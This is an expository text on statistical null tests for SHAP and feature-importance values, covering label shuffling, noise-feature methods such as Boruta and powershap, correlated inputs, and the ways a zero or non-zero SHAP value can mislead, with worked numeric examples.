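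$$H^2_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}$$

is the share of the pair's joint effect that their separate effects don't capture. For the fever-and-cough tree it is one third. A pair of features with almost no influence can have a high H², and Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model's predictions if only influential interactions matter.

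*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (2024) presents Diamond, a method for searching many feature pairs for interactions, designed to limit the expected share of false findings among those it reports. Diamond first removes the two features' separate effects from existing interaction scores, because two features with strong separate effects can otherwise score highly without interacting.

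### Three kinds of random input

Random inputs were easy to choose in the simulation because the features were independent normal variables. For real tabular data, there are at least three ways to generate random inputs, and they can lead to different results.

Independent normal draws are the simplest random inputs. They need rescaling to each column's mean and spread, and still produce impossible values, such as negative ages or 0.7 for a yes-or-no question. Shuffling each column separately avoids these by using only values from the table, but it breaks the relations between columns. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A third method keeps the correlations, for example by drawing each value from a distribution that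 depends on the rest of the row.

Two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.95 show how much this matters. In the original data the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or 0.32, so the rows lie in a narrow band along the diagonal. Independent draws have a difference with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Counting a row as far from the data if its two values differ by more than 0.95, three times the original standard deviation, gives:

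| Inputs | Share far from the data |
|---|---|
| Original rows | 0.3% |
| Independent normal draws | 50% |
| Separately shuffled columns | 50% |
| Draws that keep the correlation | 0.3% |

Thus, half of the random inputs of the first two kinds contain combinations that were practically absent from the model's training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied how models behave on such inputs. They generated 200 rows with two features between 0 and 1, which had a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to the first feature plus a little noise. The second feature had no effect. They trained a random forest and repeated this process 100 times.

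Within the band of training data, the forests' predictions were close to the correct values and depended on the first feature. In the corners without training data, they depended on both features. For example, no training row has a first feature near 1 and a second near 0, so each tree puts such a query in a leaf with rows from one end of the band or the other. If half the trees put it with rows from each end, the forest predicts about 0.5, although the correct answer is near 1. SHAP values for such inputs would attribute part of the prediction to the second feature, which would accurately describe how the forest behaves where it had no training data.

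Neural networks had a different problem. Their predictions in the corners varied much more from one network to the next, so a pattern found there in one network may be missing from another trained on similar data. A random-input test on the first network would still confirm the pattern.

Using real rows doesn't avoid these queries entirely, because SHAP itself mixes known values with background values. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in the Boston housing data, where prices are in thousands of dollars. They fitted a linear regression with all pairwise interactions, which explained 92% of the variance on test data. For one house worth 8.8, with a predicted price of 6.0, the SHAP value for the property tax rate was 448. One of the predictions used to calculate it was a price of −1,000. The overall effect on explanations of their random forest and neural network was small. A forest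 averages training outcomes, so it can't predict a price outside the range of its training data, though Hooker and Mentch's example shows that the wrong feature can still be credited.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that SHAP variants make the problem worse when they draw every absent feature independently. Analysts in that study still rated one such variant the clearest of those they saw.

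Keeping the correlations between features takes some modelling. Borgonovo and colleagues convert each column to normal scores by rank, predict each column from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the rows, add them back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. In their two-feature example with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stayed within the cloud of data, while shuffling the errors without the conversion put some points outside it. They prove that the method reproduces the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal. Real datasets may not meet that condition, and Sarpong and Commey note that any model used to keep inputs realistic needs to be checked too.

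One way to check whether the random inputs resemble real data is to train a classifier to tell the two apart. If it does well on held-out rows, the random inputs differ from the real data in ways that could affect the test. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) uses such a classifier on synthetic data and applies SHAP to it to find which values or combinations look unrealistic.

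If there is enough real data, the simplest way to keep the correlations between features is to use rows that the analyst hasn't used yet. Shuffled or independent inputs help answer other questions, such as how a loan model would treat an applicant with an unusual combination of income and debt. A pattern that appears only on those inputs may help the bank understand its model, but the bank can't use its existing loan records to check whether the pattern is true of borrowers.

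## Measuring the importance that chance alone produces

A noise feature rarely has an importance of exactly zero. In *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, Meulemeester, Mazzine Barbosa De Oliveira and Martens (2023) trained a random forest on simulated data with three informative features and three random ones. The random features got smaller SHAP values, but all six features had non-zero values in every explanation. The paper's method, CounterShapley, divides credit only among the features that must change to flip the predicted class. It gave each random feature some credit in 3% to 7% of explanations, but it also gave two of the three informative features no credit in about two thirds of them.

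A cut-off at zero importance keeps noise features, and a stricter rule can discard informative ones. Two null tests instead measure how much importance chance alone produces in the dataset being analyzed, one by shuffling the outcomes and the other by adding noise features.

### Shuffling the outcomes

Label shuffling works as follows:

1. Run the whole analysis on the real data and record each feature's global importance.
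2. Shuffle the outcomes among the rows, leaving the features in place.
3. Rerun every step that used the outcomes, including feature selection, tuning, training and the SHAP calculation, and record the importances again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled runs.
5. For each feature, count b, the number of shuffled runs in which its importance was at least as large as in the real run. Its p-value is

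$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

The hypothesis being tested is that the outcome is unrelated to all the features. If that is true, the real outcomes are one more random ordering, and a feature's real importance is equally likely to take any of the 1 + B places in the ranking. This assumes the rows are interchangeable. If a table has ten visits per patient, the analyst should move each patient's outcomes as a block.

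Many programs calculate b/B instead, but *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this value is too small. With 20 shuffles, b/B is 0.05 or less in 2 cases out of 21, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 9.5%. The error matters more when there are many features. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none were related to the outcome, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

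Skipping part of step 3 can invalidate the test. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 noise genes for 100 patients and keeps the 20 most correlated with the outcome before shuffling the outcomes. These 20 genes all have correlations of about 0.23 or more with the real outcome, positive or negative. With shuffled outcomes, each gene reaches that level only about 2% of the time. If importance increases with the strength of the correlation, all 20 noise genes will have p-values of about 0.02 or less. Repeating the selection on each shuffled outcome removes the problem, because the genes in each shuffled run are then also chosen for their chance correlation with the outcome.

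### An example with ten features

The regression on pure noise, with 100 rows and 10 independent features, shows what to expect from shuffled runs. Each coefficient had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and a feature's importance was 0.8 times the coefficient's absolute value. Now suppose the outcome is real blood pressure, scaled to a variance of 1, and three of the features are salt, coffee and sleep, with importances of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.05. With 999 shuffles, the normal distribution predicts roughly these counts:

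| Feature | Real importance | Runs where the same feature matched it | p-value | Runs where any of the ten features matched it | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Coffee | 0.18 | 24 | 0.025 | 219 | 0.22 |
| Sleep | 0.05 | 532 | 0.53 | 999 | 1.00 |

Coffee passes at the 5% level when compared only with its own shuffled importances. But the analyst would have been just as interested in any other feature that reached 0.18, and at least one of the ten features reached it in 22% of the shuffled runs. The corrected p-value accounts for this by comparing each real importance with the largest importance in each shuffled run. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of features. With 30,000 genes, Bonferroni would require about 600,000 shuffles before any gene could pass at the 5% level.

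Comparing with the largest importance is fair only if all features tend to score similarly by chance. In a forest, a continuous noise column often sets the maximum, which is hard for a yes-or-no column to exceed. Dividing each importance by that feature's average over the shuffled runs before taking the maximum makes the columns more comparable.

### Correcting a biased importance measure

In *Permutation importance*, Altmann, Tolosi and colleagues (2010) introduced label shuffling for feature importance to deal with the bias of random forests' impurity importance toward features with many categories. In one simulation, they generated 1,000 rows with 31 noise features that had 2 to 32 categories. The importances rose with the number of categories but the p-values did not, because each feature's real importance was compared with the importances it got when the labels were shuffled.

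The correction also changed the results on real data. The task was to predict which sites in plant RNA the cell edits. The features were the letters at 40 neighbouring positions and a few others, including two continuous energy measurements. By raw importance, the energy measurements ranked second and fourth. After the correction, the higher-ranked one had only moderate importance and the other appeared completely uninformative.

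Label shuffling can also detect informative features that have low importance because they are correlated with each other. In another simulation, Altmann and colleagues generated groups of up to 50 correlated features, all related to the outcome. In the largest group, the importance was split among so many features that each one's share was close to zero, but the p-values were still significant.

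The main drawback is that the model must be retrained for every shuffle. The paper recommends 50 to 100 shuffles, and fits a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to each feature's shuffled importances. With 50 shuffles, counting how many shuffled importances reach the real one can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 0.02, whereas the fitted curve can give a much smaller one. That smaller value is less trustworthy because it depends on the curve's shape beyond the largest importance in the shuffled runs. *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* compares this approach with a simpler rule that keeps a feature only if its real importance exceeds its importance in every shuffled run.

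### Adding noise features

The second test leaves the outcomes alone and puts the noise in the table:

1. Add one or more random columns, or a shuffled copy of every real column.
2. Train the model on the enlarged table and calculate every column's importance, preferably on held-out rows.
3. Record a win for each real feature that beats the most important noise feature.
4. Repeat with new noise and a new seed, and keep the features that win significantly more than half the time.

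Boruta, a package for the statistical language R, compares features with shuffled copies. Kursa and Rudnicki (2010) demonstrate it in *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* on ozone measurements with 12 possible predictors. Over 48 runs, atmospheric pressure height beat the best copy 44 times, and wind speed beat it 6 times. If wind speed and the best copy were equally likely to win each run, the probability of 6 or fewer wins for wind speed would be about 5 in 100 million. Multiplying by 12, the number of features, gives 6 in 10 million, so Boruta rejected wind speed. It also rejected the day of the month and the day of the week, which never won, and confirmed the other nine features.

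Boruta originally measured a column's importance by how much accuracy a forest loses when the column's values are shuffled. A later program, BorutaShap, uses SHAP values instead. According to the current manual, *Wrapper Algorithm for All Relevant Feature Selection* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2026), Boruta makes new copies for every run, stops after at most 100 runs, and uses a threshold of 0.01 with a Bonferroni correction.

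Those tiny probabilities treat the runs as independent, but all of them use the same table. If a noise feature correlates with the outcome in that table, it has the same advantage in every run, while the copies are reshuffled each time. In the noise regression with ten copies added, the luckiest real feature's long-run win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. It needs 66 wins in 100 runs to pass Boruta's threshold, so roughly a third of pure-noise tables would produce a false finding. That figure applies to the simple procedure above and would change under Boruta, which also drops weak features along the way. More runs reduce the noise from training and from shuffling the copies, but they can't remove chance correlations in the original table. Label shuffling doesn't have this problem, because it treats the real outcomes as one ordering among many.

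### From one noise column to five

Copying every column doubles the table's width, which slows training. *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds only one column, filled with random numbers between −1 and 1. In each run, powershap draws a new random column, trains a model on 80% of the rows and calculates mean absolute SHAP values on the rest. A feature's p-value is the share of runs in which its importance was below the random column's average importance over all runs.

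By default, powershap starts with ten runs and uses a threshold of 0.01, so a feature has to beat that average in all ten. Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out the extra 1 and gives p-values that are too small. Including the 1 would make the lowest possible value after ten runs 1/11, or about 0.09, so no feature could pass. They kept the simpler formula because it needs fewer runs. Powershap then estimates how many runs it needs for 99% statistical power (the probability of detecting a real difference) and adds more if necessary.

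The average importance of noise features is also a low threshold. In the noise regression, about 42% of them exceed it. Requiring a feature to exceed it in every run excludes many of these, but a feature that correlates with the target by chance across the whole table will often pass.

*LLpowershap* uses a stricter test. It adds five noise columns, drawn from uniform, normal, logistic, exponential and Cauchy distributions, and keeps the largest of their importances in each run. It computes SHAP values for the model's error on rows used for neither training nor early stopping. With only one noise column, this method sometimes selected as many as 15 noise features.

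LLpowershap then applies a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every importance of the real feature with every importance in the list of noise maxima. After 20 runs there are 400 pairs. If the two lists came from the same distribution, the real feature would have the higher importance in about 200 pairs, and it needs about 287 to pass at the 1% level. After 100 runs, about 60% of the pairs is enough. This test also treats runs on the same table as independent, so a noise feature whose importance is slightly high by chance in that table is more likely to pass when there are more runs.

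The paper compares these methods on simulated tables with 20 to 500 features, of which between 3% and 90% were informative. The comparison includes shapicant, a program that applies label shuffling to SHAP values. For each number of features there were 25 tables. These are the results with 10,000 rows:

| Method | Noise features selected, 20-feature tables | Noise features selected, 500-feature tables | Informative features found, out of 250 in a 500-feature table |
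|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 0 | 0.36 | 250 |
| powershap | 0.20 | 2.56 | 248 |
| BorutaShap | 0.08 | 0.08 | 140 |
| shapicant | 5.84 | 2.36 | 137 |

The first two columns of results are averages per table. BorutaShap selected hardly any noise but missed almost half of the informative features, probably because each had to score higher than the best of 500 shuffled copies. With 5,000 rows, every method found fewer of the 250 informative features: LLpowershap found 201, powershap 214, BorutaShap 66 and shapicant 85. A chi-squared test, which evaluates one feature at a time and trains no model, found 168 with 10,000 rows and selected no noise.

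The comparison isn't entirely even, because LLpowershap and powershap used early stopping and the other two did not. The simulation also left out redundant features, and its generator makes only continuous features by default. A few random columns are most likely to work well under these conditions.

### When shuffled labels stop the training

Early stopping can make label shuffling greatly underestimate the importance that chance alone produces. A boosted model starts from a constant prediction and adds trees as long as they reduce error on validation rows. When the outcomes are shuffled, the model can learn nothing that helps on those rows, so training often stops after a tree or two. The model then predicts almost the same value for everyone, and every feature's SHAP values are close to zero.

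Suppose salt is the only feature related to blood pressure, and the real model keeps improving for 600 trees. Some of those trees split on the nine noise features, giving each an importance of 0.02. If the shuffled models stop early and none of their importances exceeds 0.001, all ten features get the smallest possible p-value. Comparing each feature with the largest shuffled importance doesn't help, because that is also close to zero.

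The test has correctly rejected the hypothesis that blood pressure is unrelated to all ten features, but this is not evidence that the other nine are related to it. Altmann and colleagues noticed a similar problem when a feature's importance barely varied across shuffles, which made tiny differences look significant. They raised below-average variances to the average, but this would do little here because all the variances are tiny.

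The number of trees in each shuffled model is therefore worth checking. If most of these models have only a few trees, the analyst can repeat the test with the number fixed at 600, as in the real model. This is an exception to the rule about rerunning everything, and it may make weak real features fail the test, because a model that fits 600 trees to pure noise may give noise features more importance than they get alongside a real signal. The noise-feature test avoids this problem because its noise columns are in the same 600-tree model as salt.

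In the simulation, the 20-feature tables contained 12.6 noise features on average, and shapicant selected nearly half of them. Early stopping can't explain this, because shapicant ran without it. *LLpowershap* gives no reason. One possibility is that a model with a strong signal makes more confident predictions, so its SHAP values are larger on the log-odds scale, even for noise features. Whatever the cause, a model trained on shuffled outcomes can differ from one trained on the real outcomes in more than the feature being tested.

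### How noise columns differ from real ones

Shuffling columns separately, as Boruta does with its copies, destroys their correlations with one another and with the real columns. Suppose the table also contains the amount of sodium in each person's urine, which closely follows salt intake. A forest can use either column to predict blood pressure, so both receive importance. The shuffled copy of urinary sodium is unrelated to salt intake and blood pressure, so the real column scores much higher, even if it adds no information once salt intake is known. Reordering all the copied columns together preserves their correlations with one another but not with the real columns.

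Label shuffling preserves every correlation between features, but urinary sodium would pass that test too. Shuffling breaks its relation to blood pressure along with salt's. Both tests can show that a feature is related to the outcome in some way, but not whether it adds anything to the other features, which is a question of conditional independence. Shuffling a column after training instead of before doesn't settle that question either. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that this gives false positives for correlated features even with unlimited test data. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes a test that shuffles a column only among rows where the other features' SHAP values have similar totals.

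The type of model affects how Boruta treats redundant features. In Boruta's 2022 manual, Kursa and Rudnicki strongly advise against using XGBoost's importance scores, because XGBoost tends to use only a small set of features that is enough for prediction. Other features with the same information may then get zero importance and score below the random features. Explaining an XGBoost model with SHAP carries the same risk, since an unused column usually gets a SHAP value of zero.

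Trees are biased towards columns with many distinct values, so a useless continuous feature will usually get a higher importance than a random yes-or-no column. The random numbers in powershap differ in every row, which gives trees far more places to split than a yes-or-no feature does, so an informative yes-or-no feature can look useless by comparison.

LLpowershap's five distributions don't solve this, because all of them are continuous. Trees split on the order of the values, so they treat a random normal column almost the same as a random uniform one. LLpowershap's threshold is stricter mainly because it takes the largest of five importance values. Shuffled copies have the same number of distinct values as the original columns, but Boruta compares every feature with the highest-scoring copy, whichever column it came from. Comparing each feature with its own copy would be fairer, though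 it would need a separate correction for testing many features.

### Shuffled outcomes in a cervical-cancer study

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pretreatment prognostic nutritional index and immune status for response to preoperative neoadjuvant chemotherapy*, combined label shuffling with a rule about overfitting. They studied 92 women with cervical cancer, 60 of whom responded to chemotherapy given before surgery. They used a random forest to predict response from five features, including the prognostic nutritional index (PNI), which combines the level of a blood protein with a white blood cell count.

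They shuffled the outcomes 500 times and got a p-value of 0.006. This fits (1 + 2)/501, meaning that two shuffled runs did at least as well as the real one. They compared the forest's AUC for telling responders from non-responders, so the result is evidence that the forest found some signal, but not that any particular feature was responsible. They kept the forest's settings fixed instead of retuning it on each shuffled outcome. If the real outcomes helped choose those settings, the p-value may be somewhat too small.

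The researchers decided in advance to call the model unstable if its AUC was more than 0.10 higher on training patients than on validation patients. The averages were 0.902 and 0.739, a gap of 0.163. The model could pass one test and fail the other because a forest can learn a real pattern and also memorise a lot of noise. The rule is blunt, because forests with deep trees often fit their training rows almost perfectly even when they predict well. It also doesn't measure whether the SHAP ranking would change if the forest were retrained.

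PNI ranked first in the SHAP analysis, which used only validation patients. Because the forest had failed the stability rule, Li, He and colleagues treated the ranking as a description of the model and drew no conclusions from it about causes, treatment or even the direction of PNI's effect. Their evidence for PNI comes instead from logistic regression, in which each additional point on the index was associated with about 15% higher odds of response after adjustment for cancer stage and tumour size. The forest's AUC was not reliably better than PNI's alone.

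The same 500 shuffled forests could have provided a p-value for each feature. That would have required saving five SHAP importances per run and comparing PNI's real importance with the largest of the five.

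## What a zero or non-zero SHAP value says about the data

Neither null test can show whether urinary sodium still helps to predict blood pressure once salt intake is known. A feature can be irrelevant because it adds nothing to the other features, or in some other way, and a SHAP value, whether zero or not, often doesn't show which.

### Unused, unrelated and redundant features

A feature is *unused* if changing it never changes the model's output. It is *unrelated* if knowing it, and nothing else, doesn't help predict the outcome. It is *redundant* if it adds nothing about the outcome to someone who knows all the other features. Write X<sub>−j</sub> for all features except j, and ⊥ for "is independent of". The three definitions are then

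$$\text{unused: } f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \qquad \text{unrelated: } Y \perp X_j \qquad \text{redundant: } Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

The first describes the model and the other two describe the data. None of them implies either of the others.

A feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own can still matter in combination with another. For example, a staircase lamp is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. If each switch is independently up or down with equal probability, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both predicts it perfectly. In a model that has learned this rule, each switch has a SHAP value of +0.25 or −0.25.

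| Feature | Unused | Unrelated | Redundant | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of a column, where the model uses only the original | Yes | No | Yes | Zero | Non-zero |
| Exact duplicate, where the model averages the two columns | No | No | Yes | Non-zero | Non-zero |
| One of the two staircase switches | No | Yes | No | Non-zero | Non-zero |
| Noise column in an overfitted regression | No | Yes | Yes | Non-zero | Non-zero |

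Seven of these eight SHAP values are non-zero. A non-zero interventional value shows that the model uses the feature, but an overfitted model uses noise too. An observational value can be non-zero even when the model doesn't use the feature.

### Why a noisy copy gets credit

Suppose blood pressure depends on salt intake, measured in standard deviations from the average. Urinary sodium equals salt intake plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. The model predicts blood pressure from salt intake alone, so its prediction is 1 for a patient whose intake is one standard deviation above average, compared with an average prediction of 0. The patient's sodium reading is also 1.

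Under the observational value function, a sodium reading of 1 implies an expected salt intake of 0.8, because some of the reading is probably noise. If sodium joins first, it moves the prediction from 0 to 0.8 and salt adds the remaining 0.2. If salt joins first, it adds the whole 1 and sodium adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_{\text{sodium}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{salt}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 0.6$$

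Sodium is redundant and the model never uses it, yet it gets 40% of the credit, all from the coalition without salt. With less measurement noise, sodium's share would approach 50%. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) credits Sundararajan and Najmi with pointing out that Shapley values based on conditional distributions can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

The interventional value function gives sodium zero here, but only because this model happens to leave it out. If another model took half its prediction from each column, both would get credit, and sodium would be just as redundant as before. (How credit moves between such columns when a model is retrained is a separate question.)

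### What each value function can establish

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, add two more kinds of irrelevance. A feature is risk-irrelevant if the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it, and causally irrelevant if changing it in the world would not change the outcome. They then separate the kind of irrelevance that a method targets from the kind that a score of zero actually establishes. For Shapley values, the answer depends on the value function:

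| Value of a coalition | Kind of irrelevance | Does an irrelevant feature always get zero? | Does zero always mean irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, with absent features filled in from a baseline | Unused | Yes | No |
| Average output after an intervention sets the known features | No effect in any coalition | Yes | No |
| Average output among rows that share the known values | Redundant | No | No |
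| Accuracy of the best model restricted to the known features | Risk-irrelevant | No | Yes |

A SHAP value of zero is ambiguous in the first three rows because a feature can raise the output in some coalitions and lower it in others, and these effects can cancel. They can't cancel in the last row, because an extra feature can't make the best possible model worse. But a feature in that row can have a non-zero SHAP value even if it is useless in the full model.

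Intervening on one feature alone can leave a model's average output unchanged even when that feature has a non-zero SHAP value, because SHAP values also include the feature's effect in coalitions with other features. In the lamp model, setting one staircase switch leaves the average output at 0.5. The switch still has a SHAP value of magnitude 0.25 because it affects the output once the other switch is known.

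The counterexample for the last row is a chain of three features. Each equals the one before it plus independent noise, and the outcome equals the last feature plus noise. One can picture three gauges along a river, used to predict the water level at a bridge further down. Anyone who can read the lower gauge learns nothing more from the other two. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, worked out what each gauge adds in every order, measured as variance explained:

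| Order of joining | Upper gauge | Middle gauge | Lower gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, middle, lower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper, lower, middle | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Middle, upper, lower | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle, lower, upper | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower, upper, middle | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Lower, middle, upper | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

The upper and middle gauges are redundant, but together they get more than a third of the credit. Raskutti and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two such chains. Sage, a program that calculates Shapley values from predictive accuracy, did worse in those simulations than every other method they tried because it flagged the upstream features as important.

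A redundant gauge can still measure a cause of flooding. Extra water at the upper gauge would reach the bridge, so the upper river is a good place to build a flood defence. Someone who ruled it out because its gauge adds nothing to the forecast would be confusing prediction with cause.

Whether a feature looks useful also depends on the type of model. Suppose the outcome is the square of one column, and a second column contains that square. The second column adds no information to the first, but a linear model can't square a number, so it predicts much worse without the second column. Raskutti and colleagues use this case to show that removing a redundant feature can increase a model's risk (its expected loss).

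The distinction also changed the results on real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to tell ductal from lobular tumours in 461 patients, using 300 molecular measurements, and applied twelve importance methods. Integrated Gradients, which adds up how steeply the output changes between a baseline and the actual input, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin. The knockoff method, which tests for redundancy by comparing each feature with an artificial one that has the same correlations, gave no evidence that beta-catenin added information beyond the other features. Conversely, one microRNA hardly changed the forest's average prediction, but the knockoff method and the lasso (a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) both ranked it highly.

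### A p-value for one coalition

If SHAP values average over coalitions, one remedy is to test the coalitions separately. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, do this for a single row and a fixed classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. Take a feature j and a coalition C that doesn't contain it. The null hypothesis is that the model's output has the same distribution whether or not j joins C. The test works as follows:

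1. Keep the row's values for C and j, draw the remaining features at random from their distribution given those values, and record the model's output. Call it t. (With several draws, t can be their mean.)
2. Keep only the values for C, draw everything else, including j, and record the output in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K comparison outputs.
4. Count the comparison outputs that are at least as large as t, and calculate

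$$\hat p_{j,C} = \frac{1 + \#\{\tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K+1}$$

The formula is the same as for shuffled labels, but here a small p-value means that j tends to raise the model's output when C is known. To test whether j lowers it, the analyst runs the procedure on 1 − f.

The link to SHAP is the average contribution γ, the expected output with j minus the expected output without it. SHAP values are weighted averages of these contributions. When each output comes from a single draw, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

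$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{j,C}] \le 1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma_{j,C}$$

No single draw can raise the output by more than 1, so if the average rise is γ, the output with j must be larger in at least a fraction γ of comparisons. For negative γ, there is also a lower bound of (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1).

These bounds are loose. For the upper one to fall below 0.05, the contribution must exceed 0.95, so the feature must move the model almost all the way from a certain "no" to a certain "yes". A whole SHAP value φ relates to the broader hypothesis that feature j makes no difference in any coalition. Teneggi and colleagues combine the separate p-values by doubling their weighted average, which gives an expected p-value of at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)). A SHAP value must therefore be about 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of 0.05 or less.

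Their experiment with blood smears shows how much this can miss. They trained a neural network to detect trophozoites, a form of the malaria parasite, with over 99% validation accuracy, and treated the four quadrants of each image as features. In an image with one infected cell, the quadrant containing it had a SHAP value near 1, and all eight of its coalition tests gave p-values near zero. Another image had infected cells in two quadrants, each with a SHAP value near 0.5. For each of these quadrants, the test rejected the null hypothesis in the four coalitions that excluded the other infected quadrant, but not in the four that included it. The separate tests thus revealed that the two quadrants were redundant. The SHAP value of 0.5 gives only an upper bound of about 1 on the combined p-value, which is no evidence that either quadrant matters, although both clearly do.

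The test requires random draws from the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, and analysts seldom know that distribution. For the blood smears, Teneggi and colleagues instead filled the masked quadrants with an average over the training images. Each coalition also needs its own test, which for 20 features means 524,288 tests per feature.

Like SHAP values, the test never uses the outcomes, so it can give a small p-value even for the fever-and-cough tree fitted to lottery tickets. Suppose an analyst divides the tree's outputs by 80, so that they run from 0 to 1, and tests cough for the patient with both symptoms when fever is known. The output is always 1 when cough is known, and 1 or 0 with equal probability when it is unknown, so γ is 0.5 and the expected p-value from single draws is also about 0.5. The analyst can lower the p-value just by querying the tree more often.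 If each output is the average of ten draws, a comparison average reaches 1 only once in 1,024 tries, and with K = 99 the p-value is usually 0.01.

### When the top-ranked feature is logically irrelevant

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares SHAP with a definition of feature relevance from logic. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing them at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Such a set is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature that belongs to no minimal set is logically irrelevant to that prediction.

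Huang and Marques-Silva's follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), includes a function of four yes-or-no inputs that shows how SHAP values and logical relevance can disagree. The function can be described as a machine that runs if its master switch and exactly two of its three ordinary switches are on, which is true in 3 of the 16 rows of its truth table. In the row where all four switches are on, the machine is stopped. The three ordinary switches guarantee this whatever the master switch does, and no set of switches that leaves out any of those three is enough to guarantee it. The master switch is therefore logically irrelevant to the result in that row.

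For SHAP, let all 16 rows serve as background. What the master switch adds depends only on how many ordinary switches are already known to be on:

| Ordinary switches known | Chance of running, master unknown | Chance of running, master known | Contribution of master |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight, so the master switch gets the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four values must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each ordinary switch. A bar plot for this row would put the master switch on top even though it is irrelevant.

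The opposite error also occurs. For example, suppose a rule with three inputs copies the second if the first is 1 and the third if the first is 0. When all three are 1, the first input belongs to a minimal set but gets a SHAP value of exactly zero because its contributions cancel. Learning its value raises the expected output by a quarter when only the second input is known and lowers it by a quarter when only the third is known.

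Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one in at least one row, and in 11.9%, a relevant feature had a SHAP value of zero in at least one row. Each function has 16 rows, so counting by function makes the problem look more common than it is for a single prediction. The ranking was wrong in about 10% of all rows. In decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets, it was wrong in 3% to 59% of rows. The follow-up proves that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, but this doesn't show how often trained models resemble them.

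Logical relevance and average contribution are different targets, which is the natural reply to Huang and Marques-Silva's conclusion that Shapley values are inadequate for explanation. Someone who knows only that the master switch is on should double the estimated chance that the machine is running, from 3/16 to 3/8, and this increase contributes to the switch's SHAP value. Once a coalition guarantees the prediction, every further contribution is zero, as Huang and Marques-Silva show themselves. A feature's SHAP value therefore comes entirely from coalitions that leave the prediction open, and logical relevance does not measure how much the feature changes the odds in those coalitions. The master switch's SHAP value would be zero if the switch were on in every background row, as with cough in the fever tree.

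This reply answers the objection that SHAP's arithmetic is itself misleading, but doesn't help a reader who wanted the logical answer. An operator who wants to start the machine has to turn off one ordinary switch and leave the master alone, so a ranking with the master first points to the wrong switch. The signs of the SHAP values would help, because the master's is positive and the others are negative, but a bar plot of absolute values doesn't show them.

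### Replacing the average with the minimum

For data analysts, the more common worry is redundancy, and Zheng and Raskutti propose a small change to the Shapley formula to detect it. They keep the contributions to predictive accuracy but take the smallest instead of the average:

$$\text{MinShap}_j = \min_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \big[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\big]$$

For the river gauges, the smallest numbers in the three columns are 0, 0 and 1, so only the lower gauge survives.

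The method assumes null monotonicity, which means that if a feature adds nothing to some coalition, it adds nothing to any larger one. The staircase switches violate this assumption. Each adds nothing alone, so MinShap gives both zero, although together they determine whether the lamp is on.

The assumption can also fail when an important variable is missing from the table. Suppose a thermometer reading equals the true temperature plus a known error, both with variance 1, and the outcome depends on the true temperature, which nobody recorded. The error alone predicts nothing, but using it alongside the reading raises the explained variance from 0.5 to 1, because the model can subtract the error from the reading. The error's Shapley value is 0.25, but MinShap gives it zero.

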